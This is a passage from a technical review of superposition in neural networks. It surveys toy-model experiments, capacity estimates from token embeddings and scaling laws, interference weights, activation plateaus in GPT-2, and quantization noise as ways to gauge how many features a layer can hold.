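The weights follow a simple pattern in which each feature switches on a set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. Two features share about half a neuron on average. The input weights are around 0.34 inside a feature's set and slightly negative outside it, and the output weights approximately invert this mapping from features to neurons. To test whether the sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with a set of the same size. In every case, the second feature then had the strongest output.

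They also rebuilt the network by hand from a list of each feature's set of neurons and three numbers: the weight inside a set, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. With the trained network's own sets, the loss was 1.13 times the original's, and a designed code with five neurons per feature did equally well. The trained network's code resembles the random sets of neurons that Adler and Shavit, and Hänni and colleagues, used in their constructions, but it came out of ordinary training.

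A simplified storage problem shows why the exponent matters so much. Take 100 features that are +1 or −1 with a total probability of 0.02 and otherwise 0, and store them in 50 dimensions with every overlap equal to 0.1 in size. The table gives the expected error summed over all features, for linear readings:

| Strategy | Squared error | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 50 features, drop 50 | 1 | 1 |
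| Keep all, plain projection | 2 | 0.14 |
| Keep all, readings multiplied by 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| Keep all, readings multiplied by 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 |

Under squared error, sharing can at best match dropping half the features. The fourth power penalizes many small errors lightly compared with one large error, so sharing does far better, and reducing the readings slightly improves the result further. The trained network also reduced its readings, and its outputs had only 0.81 times the correct slope. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to similarly even errors.

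The same 50 neurons hold 50 or 100 virtual neurons, depending on how the loss weighs small errors against large ones. The tolerance s² therefore has to come from whatever scores the layer's output, not from the layer alone.

### Scoring only the active feature

The forum post *Alternative Models of Superposition*, by Roe and Goldstein, describes an extreme case in which a linear network was trained to pass 100 features through two dimensions. Each training example had one target feature with a value of up to 1, and nearly all examples also had other active features with values of up to 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target. Roe and Goldstein then activated one feature at a time and checked whether its own output was the largest. This was true for 31 of the 100 features in the network they show, and with sparser inputs they could easily get more than 50.

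This works because a direction always has a larger dot product with itself than with any other direction of the same length, so any number of equal-length directions in a plane can pass such a test. But 100 evenly spaced directions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so when the reading for one feature is 1, the reading for each of its neighbors is 0.998. Commenters objected that ignoring the inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, since later layers need readings with little interference. One reported that researchers at Apollo had tried nearly the same loss and reached that conclusion. Roe and Goldstein, who had spent about 30 hours on the work, replied that real models might have ways to handle a lot of interference effectively.

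This result suggests that the number of features a layer can hold depends on how we define "hold". Two dimensions can serve dozens of features if a later step only has to pick the strongest one, but not if it has to use several readings at once.

### Where trained networks start to fail

Trained networks have computed far fewer logical functions than the near-quadratic constructions. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with 32 on/off inputs to compute whether at least one clause in a list was true, where each clause was an AND of four inputs. With 16, 32 or 64 neurons, training errors began to build up once there were as many clauses as neurons.

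The bit-counting limit doesn't explain why errors start there, because specifying 16 such clauses takes about 200 bits and the network with 16 neurons has 545 weights and biases. But the task was strict, since every negative example satisfied three of some clause's four inputs. Constructions that are efficient for very wide layers may also have no advantage at 16 neurons.

The same work shows that networks share neurons between computations even when they have enough neurons to keep the computations separate. Sixteen neurons are more than enough to compute eight two-input ANDs separately, but training spread the ANDs over overlapping sets of neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to find an overlapping solution because there are many more of them than separate ones.

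In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) added neurons without adding nonzero weights, to test whether shared neurons limit accuracy. They split each neuron into several, divided its input connections among them, and continued training. In their first example, which had eight clauses of four inputs each, a network of eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting every neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each clause's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the connections were divided at random.

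The first of these gains comes partly from the information the split adds about which inputs belong together. The random split adds no such information, so its smaller gain is better evidence that collisions between features were harmful. Two clauses of four inputs collide completely only if all eight inputs reach the same neuron. After a random split in two, there are twice as many neurons, but each has about a 1 in 2⁸ chance of keeping all eight inputs, so such collisions become about 128 times rarer. By the same estimate, the random split also leaves about a third of the clauses without any neuron that receives all four of their inputs, which may be why it helps less.

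The gains were largest when there were many clauses for few neurons, but they leveled off beyond about 16 clauses for eight neurons. At these sizes, the number of neurons limits accuracy separately from the number of weights.

### Features that occur together

Most of these experiments use independent features, but the features of language are correlated. Elhage and colleagues trained some networks on features that were always active together. The networks gave these features perpendicular directions when there was room. With less room, they placed the features side by side, so that the interference between them was positive. With even less, they represented only the sum of the features.

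*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the artificial data with text. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each feature is 1 if its word occurs in a passage and 0 otherwise. The network is Elhage and colleagues' compressing network, with a ReLU at the output.

Interference often helps here. The word "Beatles" is too rare to get a nearly separate direction, and the network hardly recovers it when it is the only active word. In real passages, related words contribute to its reading, and the network explains more than half of its variance. The context improved the reading in 81% of the passages containing the word. When the related words occur without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress most of the false signal.

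In the limiting case, all m feature values depend on only n underlying quantities, such as the topics of a passage. A linear readout can then recover every feature exactly, however large m is, because the interference supplies the part of the signal missing from the feature's own direction. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favors this linear solution because the squared lengths of its directions add up to only n. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, which brings the total to about m.

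In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted the words for which a readout explained at least half the variance. A linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout. The total is 4,595 words, or 5.7 per dimension. This count can't be compared with the formulas for independent features, because the words are not independent.

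Correlations between inputs also make the arrangement less random. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared networks trained from different random starting points, each with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The pattern of overlaps between classes correlated at only 0.17 between networks when the inputs were uncorrelated, but at 0.80 when correlations extended across all the inputs. Formulas that assume random directions may therefore overestimate or underestimate interference in a language model.

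### From toy networks to language models

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, both for storing features and for computing them. They can't provide a count for GPT-2 small, because the count depends on four things that the experimenters chose but that are unknown for a language model: the number of features, how often each is active, how much each matters, and which errors the loss penalizes.

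The most serious difference between these networks and language models is the loss. In nearly all of these networks, the loss measures the error in each output feature separately, whereas a language model's loss measures only its prediction of the next token. In a language model, an error in reading a feature therefore matters only as far as it changes that prediction, perhaps many layers later. A layer might tolerate large errors in features that have little influence on the current prediction and almost none in others, so a single exponent or a single s² may not describe it.

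Most of the networks also have at most a few hundred neurons and only one hidden layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim saw similarly even errors in a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, but they didn't check whether it used the same code. They list deeper networks as an open question. In a deeper network, errors pass from layer to layer, and it is unclear whether the shared codes survive this.

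The compressed-computation dispute shows how easy it is to misjudge even a small network. Researchers knew its features, its task and the loss of the best solution without sharing, but it still took a separate investigation to show that the network's advantage over that solution came from the mixing term. There is no such baseline for an MLP layer in a language model, because nobody knows what loss it would reach without superposition.

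## Estimating tolerated interference from a model's weights

Experimenters choose the loss of a toy network, but nobody chooses how much interference a language model tolerates. Training may leave traces of this tolerance in the weights, which anyone can inspect if the model is released. Researchers have looked for these traces in the similarity of token embeddings, in how loss falls as models get wider, and in the effective connections between features.

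### Token embeddings as a yardstick

A language model first replaces each token (a word or word fragment) with a vector from its embedding matrix. This vector has the same dimension as the residual stream. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, treats these vectors as a sample of the directions a model uses and estimates the tolerated overlap from them.

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of token embeddings. In most of the larger models, nearly all pairs lie close to zero, with a longer tail on the positive side.
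2. Attribute the tail to meaning. It contains pairs such as "cat" and "cats", which ought to be similar. The other similarities are accidental.
3. Set ε to the mean of all the similarities plus two standard deviations, which should roughly mark where the accidental ones end.
4. Assume that the model accepts the same accidental overlap between any two feature directions.
5. Calculate how many directions fit into the stream at that overlap.

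Of the 45 models that Guha lists, 31 have an ε below 0.1 and 14 have an ε above 0.2, with none in between. In the high group, the average similarity is usually between 0.1 and 0.9, so the embeddings all point partly in the same direction. Guha calculates capacities only for the low group.

For the last step, Guha first tried a formula based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, with its constant fitted to random vectors. For Llama 2 7B, a model with 4,096 stream dimensions and an ε of 0.0645, it allowed only 277 directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha concluded that training packs directions far better than chance does. To imitate this, he used gradient descent to spread up to 32,000 vectors in up to 4,096 dimensions, with a penalty on the 40th to 60th power of each overlap, which mainly pushes down the largest ones. The results roughly followed

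m = n·exp(nε²/1.293),

where n is the width of the stream. In this formula the overlap depends on m/n, the number of directions per dimension, and not on m alone. Its average error was 8%, compared with 975% for the original form refitted to the same data. For the capacities of individual models, Guha used a version with four fitted constants. The last column of this table gives the ε that random directions would have, for comparison:

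| Model | Width n | ε | Capacity | ε of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 460,000 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 6.4 million | 0.031 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.059 | 1.2 billion | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 120 billion | 0.016 |
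| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.022 |

These capacities cover everything that needs a direction in the stream. In Llama 2 7B, the tokens take about 64,000 of the 40 million directions, one for reading each token and one for predicting it. The rest are available for other features.

### How far the count moves

The two 70B models in the table have the same width, but one has an ε of 0.100 and the other an ε of 0.044. Their capacities differ by a factor of nearly 200 million. Guha treats Llama 2 70B as an outlier and warns that absolute capacities are unreliable because they depend exponentially on ε².

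The choice of two standard deviations matters just as much. Guha calls it a heuristic, and the argument includes no reason to prefer two over one or three. If the mean similarity in Llama 2 7B is close to zero, one standard deviation gives a capacity of about 100,000, two give 40 million, and three give 60 billion.

The packing formula adds more uncertainty. For Llama 2 7B, the version with one constant gives 2.2 billion directions, over 50 times the 40 million from the version with four, although both fit the optimized vectors well. The largest set Guha optimized had 32,000 vectors, so even the lower estimate extrapolates by a factor of more than a thousand.

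GPT-2 small isn't among the 45 models, but we can put its two widths into both versions of the formula:

| ε | n = 768, four constants | n = 3,072, four constants | n = 3,072, one constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,700 | 520,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.06 | 8,800 | 2.6 million | 16 million |
| 0.07 | 17,000 | 15 million | 350 million |
| 0.08 | 35,000 | 89 million | 12 billion |
| 0.09 | 75,000 | 600 million | 700 billion |

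The capacity formula summarizes what one optimization method achieved, so a better arrangement of directions can exceed it. At ε = 5/53, the version with four constants allows 1.4 billion directions in 3,072 dimensions, while the polynomial construction provides 22 billion at the same overlap. Guha presents capacity as an upper limit on the available directions, and says that a model need not use them all, but this method does not establish such a limit. Alon's proven limit is far too high to be useful.

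### Does token similarity measure a tolerance?

The comparison between 277 directions and 32,000 tokens is misleading. The packing formulas apply to sets in which no pair overlaps by more than ε, but many pairs of tokens do, because ε is set two standard deviations above the mean similarity. If the similarities followed a bell curve, 2.3% of pairs would exceed ε, and each token in Llama 2 7B would overlap by more than ε with about 700 others.

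Random directions in n dimensions have a mean similarity of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n, so Guha's estimator gives ε = 2/√n regardless of their number. In 4,096 dimensions this is 0.031, about half the value for Llama 2 7B. By this measure, the trained embeddings overlap more than random ones, so the measurement is not evidence that training packs them better.

The formula gives a capacity of about 86,000 for an untrained model of the same width. Training raises this to 40 million only by making tokens more similar to each other, and some of that extra similarity presumably reflects meaning. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between word features that occur together can strengthen a reading. The two-standard-deviation cutoff excludes the most similar pairs, but those pairs still raise the standard deviation.

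Within the low group, Guha finds that wider models tend to have a smaller ε. He suggests that they may favor reliable readings over a larger capacity, and also considers a ceiling on the number of useful features and confounding with overall model size. But the baseline for random directions, 2/√n, also falls with width. Relative to that baseline, ε rises with width in the Llama 3.1 family, from 1.8 times the random value for the 8B model to 2.0 times for the 70B model and 3.1 times for the 405B model.

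Each position in a text has exactly one token, so two token embeddings are never looked up at the same position. Their overlap therefore can't cause interference between them until attention brings in information from other positions. The first layer only has to distinguish the tokens, which it can do even if their embeddings overlap a lot. The same overlap could be harmful for features that are active together.

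### Tied embeddings and the common direction

Nearly all the models in the high group use a single matrix both to embed tokens and to predict them. The model computes each token's score, or logit, as the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's output direction. Adding the same vector to every output direction changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The output directions can therefore share a large common component, which makes all the cosines high without affecting the predictions.

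This may explain why some models have a high ε, though a few models with a shared matrix have a low ε and some with separate matrices have a high one. A high average similarity doesn't show that a model tolerates a lot of interference, or that it lacks superposition. Garg and colleagues' nearly parallel feature directions have cosines close to one, but a linear readout can still separate them. GPT-2 small uses a shared matrix, so its ε would be hard to interpret.

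If a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the estimator can also give two different tolerances for the same residual stream, depending on which matrix it uses. Guha found that in such models a token's embedding and its output direction are largely perpendicular, and that the two matrices have noticeably different distributions of similarities.

### From the stream to the neurons

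Guha argues that the estimate should extend from tokens to features because every attention and MLP layer reads the stream through dot products, so features must be distinguishable in the same space as the embeddings. He calls the extension a hypothesis and suggests testing it by measuring overlaps in the intermediate layers.

Even if the hypothesis holds, it applies only to the residual stream, and the embedding matrix doesn't determine which overlaps are acceptable among the neurons of an MLP layer. If we assume the same ε for both spaces in GPT-2 small, the formula with four constants gives the neurons 300 times as many directions as the stream at ε = 0.06, and 8,000 times as many at ε = 0.09.

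ε also doesn't determine the tolerated noise variance s², because the variance depends on how many features are active. In Llama 2 7B, if the mean similarity is near zero, the mean squared overlap is about 0.001. With k independent active features of size 1, the interference variance is then about 0.001·k, so the same embeddings are compatible with a tolerated variance of 0.01 for ten active features or 0.05 for fifty.

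### Loss that falls as one over the width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from scaling laws, the regular decline of a language model's loss as the model grows. They trained versions of Elhage and colleagues' compressing network with 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions. Some features occurred much more often than others, and the researchers used a modified form of weight decay to control how many features the network represented.

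When Liu and colleagues pushed the lengths of the feature directions toward zero, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, and its loss was about equal to the loss from the features it left out. The rate at which this loss fell with width depended on how steeply feature frequencies declined from the most common to the rarest.

Pushing the lengths toward one instead made the network represent every feature. The loss then fell approximately as 1/n for three very different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. A mean squared overlap of about 1/n explains this, since doubling the width n then halves the squared error from interference. The loss falls faster than 1/n if a few features are much more frequent than the rest.

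To apply the idea to language models, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and the output matrix as the set of feature directions. Suppose the final stream vector points exactly along the output direction of the correct token. Every other token then gets a score proportional to the overlap between its direction and the correct token's. When overlaps are small, the part of the prediction loss that depends on width is proportional to the mean squared overlap, which is proportional to 1/n.

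They measured these overlaps in four families of models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The mean squares roughly followed 1/n, but the data were noisy and Liu and colleagues didn't fit a line to them. For the losses, they fitted the formula

L = C/n^α + constant,

with the same C and α for all models and a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset. This makes 18 parameters, 16 of which are constants. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. From the published scaling law of the Chinchilla models they inferred a similar value of 0.88 ± 0.06.

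This is a consistency check on superposition. The result is what we would expect if interference limits a model's loss, but we can't use it to determine a tolerance or a number of features. The mean squared overlap hardly changes once the number of features m is much larger than the number of dimensions n. For GPT-2 small, which has roughly 50,000 output directions in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is only 1.5% below 1/768, the limit for infinitely many features. The overlaps in the output matrix are also weak evidence because random vectors have a mean squared overlap of 1/n too.

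The exponent doesn't show where in the network the interference occurs. Model families usually widen their MLP layers in proportion to the residual stream, so a loss inversely proportional to the stream's width is also inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output matrix, but that they don't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

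### Could the size of the loss give a count?

The coefficient C might contain more information than the exponent. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) worked out how C depends on the features in the same toy model when all features are equally frequent. They found that the 1/n law holds only above a critical width of order k·ln(m/k). In narrower networks, some features get a direction and others are barely represented, even though all are statistically alike, and the loss depends only weakly on width. Even these networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

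Well above the critical width, the total squared error is proportional to

k²·ln(m/k)/n.

The number of features appears only inside the logarithm, so with 50 features active at a time, going from 10,000 features to a million raises the error by a factor of only 1.9. A small mistake in the measured coefficient would therefore greatly change the inferred count. Also, a language model's loss isn't a squared error on features.

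The formula constrains the number of active features more tightly. Assuming the unknown constant is one, if a 768-dimensional stream is above the critical width and represents a million equally frequent features, at most about 80 can be active at once. This estimate depends on whether the toy model describes language models correctly, and the exponent alone isn't enough to show that it does. Unequal frequencies also raise the critical width.

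### Other explanations for the exponent

Liu and Gore (2026) write in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the mainstream explanation of scaling laws traces them to the data. If a model learns frequent features or skills first, and their frequencies follow a power law, the loss from what it hasn't learned also follows a power law. The exponent then depends on the data, so a value near 1 in several model families would be something of a coincidence. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies are roughly proportional to 1/rank. In their toy network without much superposition, such frequencies make loss fall much more slowly than they measured. This favors superposition if tokens are the right features, but more abstract features may have a different frequency distribution.

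Averaging can also produce a loss proportional to 1/n. If many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, averaging n of them reduces the squared error by a factor of n. Liu and colleagues mention a model of this kind by Song and colleagues and argue that it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. But it predicts the same exponent, so measuring the exponent more precisely won't rule out the averaging explanation.

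The effect of depth is harder to separate from that of width, because wider models in a family usually have more layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. It attributes this to many similar layers averaging out their errors, but acknowledges that other mechanisms could have the same effect. A fit that includes only width will count some of the benefit of depth as a benefit of width.

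Liu and Gore therefore fitted separate terms for training time, width and depth. They fixed the exponents at the values their theory predicts and adjusted only the coefficients. The Pythia models cover too small a range of sizes to test the width term well, but the Chinchilla models gave it stronger support. Their formula predicts that the best-shaped model with a given number of parameters has a width term twice as large as its depth term.

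Liu and colleagues found that parameter count grows roughly as n^2.5, where n is the width. Since parameter count is proportional to n² times depth, depth grows roughly as √n. If two thirds of the size-dependent loss falls as 1/n and one third as 1/√n, a fit on width alone would give an exponent of about 0.83. This is within one standard error of the Chinchilla value of 0.88 and two standard errors below the 0.91 from the other fit. An exponent near 0.9 is therefore compatible with interference causing only part of the size-dependent loss.

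### Interference weights

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe the connections between features using virtual weights. The virtual weight uᵢⱼ is the effect of feature j on output i, where the feature affects the output linearly. We calculate it by multiplying the feature's direction through the weight matrices that lead to the output. If the features are in superposition, almost every feature has a nonzero virtual weight to almost every output, including unrelated ones. Olah and colleagues call these accidental connections interference weights.

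They propose two definitions. Under the first, interference is the observed virtual weight minus the ideal one, which the network would have if it didn't need to compress its features. The second involves setting a virtual weight to zero and measuring how much the loss rises; the weight is real if the loss goes up. The definitions can give different results. If a connection should have a weight of 1 but compression has shrunk it to 0.8, the interference is −0.2 under the first definition, while the whole weight is real under the second.

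The first toy network passes 100 features through 20 dimensions and is meant to return each one unchanged. Each feature is active 2% of the time. In this network, the virtual weight from feature j to output i is the dot product of the two feature directions, so the interference weights are the overlaps between different features' directions.

We could therefore estimate the noise from such weights with the earlier variance formula, replacing the squared overlaps with the squared interference weights. For 100 evenly spread unit vectors, and features that are ±1 when active, the noise variance at each output is 0.02 × (100/20 − 1) = 0.08. The same calculation works for a real layer if we know its features, how much each one varies, and which of the virtual weights are interference.

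### Evidence from a one-layer model

The evidence that real models have interference weights comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper that used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the MLP layer of a one-layer language model. Since no further layer follows, each feature affects the token scores almost linearly, and we can calculate its virtual weight to every token. These weights should contain interference because the features share first the neurons and then the narrower residual stream.

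Olah and colleagues found the same patterns in these weights as in their toy network. For a feature that responds to Hebrew text, the distribution of virtual weights looked similar to the toy network's. When they trained two toy networks from different random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two. The earlier paper had reported a similar pattern in two one-layer models. Olah and colleagues described their note as preliminary and asked readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

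For a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text, interference weights and real weights overlapped in size, so a threshold was not enough to separate them. A second toy network, which had to compute random combinations of 128 features through 16 dimensions, reproduced this overlap.

Testing each weight's effect on the loss would avoid relying on the weight's size, but the number of weights grows as the square of the number of features, reaching 25 billion for two layers of 157,000 features each. Olah and colleagues therefore tried indicators that take less computation, such as how often a weight has an effect and how large that effect is on average. In the toy network, these worked better for finding the weights that mattered most to the loss than for finding every real weight.

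### Could their size serve as a noise estimate?

We may be able to estimate the noise without classifying every weight. If two separately trained models have the same real weights and independent interference weights, half the average squared difference between their corresponding weights estimates the interference variance per weight. Olah and colleagues didn't propose this calculation, and it would require matching the two models' features. It may also fail for fully trained models, because Olah and colleagues found that longer training made the interference weights in their first toy network more structured.

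Large interference weights can also cause little noise. In another toy network, Olah and colleagues used two sets of features that were never active at the same time. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. These large negative weights can only lower outputs that should already be zero, and the final ReLU removes the effect. With the variance formula, we would count them as noise unless we also accounted for which features occur together.

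Interference weights therefore cannot be used to set an upper limit on the number of features or to check a predicted count for consistency. Unlike the other two methods, they could eventually provide a direct measurement of the noise that each feature receives in an MLP layer. But the model might tolerate several times that much noise before its predictions got worse. Finding that limit requires adding noise to the model and observing when its output changes.

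## Estimating tolerated noise by disturbing activations

Adding enough noise to a model's activations must eventually make its output go wrong. The model works without added noise, so the interference it already carries is presumably smaller than the noise needed to make it fail. A limit on interference would limit the number of features through m ≤ n(1 + s²/p). Researchers have disturbed activations by pushing them in chosen directions, rounding them, and training networks under attack.

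### A common scale for noise and interference

To compare added noise with interference, we need both in the same units. A disturbance of length r in a random direction changes the reading along any given unit direction by a random amount with variance r²/n. If k features of size 1 are active, the activations have a length of about √k. So if the disturbance's squared length is a fraction η of the activations' squared length, it adds a variance of about ηk/n to each reading.

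In a layer with many more features than dimensions, interference has a variance of about k/n, which corresponds to η = 1 on this scale. This is as much noise as adding a random vector of the same length as the activation vector would cause.

### Plateaus in GPT-2 small

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token pieces of web text. They changed the residual stream at the last token after the first of the 12 blocks, then ran the remaining blocks as usual. They measured the resulting change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when the new and original probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

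In one version of the experiment, they rotated the activation vector toward a random direction without changing its length. When the vector came from real text, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat stretch an activation plateau. For an artificial vector, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, the output changed right away.

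A rotation by 40 degrees shrinks the original vector to 77% of its length and adds a random component 64% as long as the original. Relative to the weakened signal, η is tan² 40°, or 0.70. GPT-2 small therefore tolerates random noise with about 70% of the variance of the interference that a crowded stream would produce.

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation toward a real activation from an unrelated text than toward an artificial one. They took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive along feature directions, since the difference between two real activations is a combination of features.

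Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving toward another activation also removes part of the current one, and this removal has a large effect by itself. They repeated the experiment at layer 6 on about two million tokens, using the difference between two other activations as the direction. They tried disturbances of length up to 101; the average distance between two real activations is 82. Differences between real activations now had almost the same effect as differences between artificial ones, and both changed the output more than directions chosen uniformly at random.

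### Error correction and its rivals

Heimersheim and Mendel explain the plateaus as error correction. They assume that a real activation contains about 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random disturbance slightly changes the readings of all 20,000 features. If later layers suppress small changes, as the theory of computation in superposition predicts, the output stays the same. Moving toward another real activation concentrates the change in fewer features, so it should cross the threshold for suppression sooner.

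The second part of this explanation is doubtful given their own figures. The difference between two real activations involves about 200 features, each of which changes by 0.07 per unit of distance. A random direction changes a typical feature reading by only 0.036, but it changes 20,000 readings, and about 500 of these rise by at least 0.07 by chance. If all features had the same threshold, random directions should do at least as much damage as directions between real activations. That prediction agrees better with Lee and Heimersheim's result than with the original one.

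A commenter on the GPT-2 report objected that plateaus don't require superposition, because many slightly different inputs have the same correct answer, and a model that answers correctly must therefore keep its output nearly constant around real activations. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't distinguish between models with and without superposition, but said the objection doesn't explain how a model keeps its output constant. When he disturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random activations disappeared, so the effect doesn't come from the final conversion to probabilities.

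In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's in GPT-2 Large. For some pairs of prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's, changed abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's. These plateaus became flatter with each additional layer. The plateaus come mainly from the MLP layers, since holding the MLP outputs constant removed them completely, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalization still had them.

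MLP layers therefore do suppress disturbances, but they could do so without treating features separately. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating activations toward single candidate features and toward mixtures of two. They obtained many of the candidates from matched prompts, for example by subtracting the average activation for sentences about "she" from the average for the same sentences about "he". They then modeled the response as a function of

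Σ cᵢ |uᵢ·δ|^q,

where δ is the disturbance, uᵢ is a candidate direction and cᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it. If q = 2, mixtures are as effective as single directions once we adjust for differences in sensitivity. The response then has at most n independent axes, so it can't single out more than n feature directions. If q is above 2, a mixture needs a larger disturbance than a single direction to have the same effect, as we would expect if the layers suppress each feature's small changes separately.

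The median q was 2.30 for the directions from matched prompts and about 2.0 for random ones. The result for matched prompts held in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The effect is small, since at q = 2.3 an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single direction. This could be because the candidate directions match the true features only imperfectly. In a toy network with 1,024 neurons and known features, q was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

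In the toy network, q was highest when there were the most features per neuron, but going from 4 to 16 features per neuron changed q less than these errors in direction did, so q may not be a reliable way to count features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also found in preliminary work that some directions with a high q don't otherwise behave like features.

Other experiments suggest that layers correct whole activations instead of single features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from the directions that a sparse autoencoder had found, and these had no plateaus around them. If the layers cleaned each feature independently, any sparse combination of true features should have one. (The autoencoder's directions may not be the true features, however.)

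*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) compared real activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with artificial ones that had the same mean and covariance. The layers tended to push pairs of real activations apart, while pairs of artificial ones usually shared a single region. As artificial activations passed through more layers, they behaved more like real ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as a set of basins that attract activations toward places where the model produces coherent text.

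*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found similar regions in OLMo and Qwen2 models. Untrained models had none, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. Unrelated prompts usually lay in different regions, with one abrupt change between them, while similar prompts seemed to share a region. Such regions could exist with any number of features, even fewer than the number of dimensions.

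### Rounding as a noise gauge

Linsefors guessed that networks work well in low-precision arithmetic because noise, not the number of digits, limits how much information their activations can carry. If interference makes a reading uncertain by 0.1, keeping its thousandths is useless. Rounding to multiples of a step Δ adds an error with a variance of about Δ²/12. If she is right, this error should be harmless until it is comparable to the noise already present, so the largest harmless step would give an estimate of that noise.

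Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, measured the rounding noise in Llama-3.1-8B for several number formats. In these formats, small blocks of numbers share a scale, which is set by the largest number in the block. They report the ratio of signal to noise in decibels, which is −10·log₁₀ η. The last column of the table converts η into the variance of a single reading, ηk/n, for 100 active features in 3,072 neurons:

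| Format | Signal to noise | Relative noise η | Noise variance per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | 40.4 dB | 0.00009 | 0.000003 |
| 8-bit floating point | 31.5 dB | 0.0007 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit floating point | 20.6 dB | 0.0087 | 0.0003 |

Eight bits are almost enough to preserve full performance. When Chen and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model in the two 8-bit formats, its final losses were 2.676 and 2.677, compared with 2.673 at the usual 16 bits.

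Rounding activations to 4 bits noticeably harms a model. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula to the losses of models trained with 4-bit rounding. For a model with 594 million parameters and 100 billion training tokens, rounding only the activations raises the loss by about 0.03. By the paper's formula for unrounded models, this is about as harmful as removing a sixth of the parameters. The most sensitive activations are the MLP layer's neurons, which are the inputs to its second matrix. A few of them are extremely large, so the other neurons in the same block are rounded on a coarse scale.

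Damage therefore seems to begin between η = 0.0007 and η = 0.0087. But interference from 100 active features in 3,072 neurons would have a variance of about 0.033, over a hundred times the 4-bit rounding noise. If noise of that size already limited the readings, adding 1% more should be almost harmless. The 8-bit results fit Linsefors's guess, but the 4-bit results don't fit its simplest form.

They don't refute it either. The model rounds its activations again at every matrix multiplication, so the errors of many layers add up. The decibel figures also pool activations with weights and gradients, and they come from a different model than the losses.

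The number of bits alone is a poor guide to the noise. *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of the activations collapsed almost completely with evenly spaced 4-bit integers, but not with formats that use several levels of scaling.

### Training for robustness

Noise from outside and interference should compete for the same tolerance. If outside noise adds a variance of σ² to each reading, only s² − σ² is left for interference, and the limit becomes

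m ≤ n(1 + (s² − σ²)/p).

With 3,072 neurons, p = 0.001 and s² = 0.05, outside noise of 0.02 lowers the limit from 157,000 features to about 95,000. We might therefore learn something about the tolerance by training networks under noise and measuring how many features they lose.

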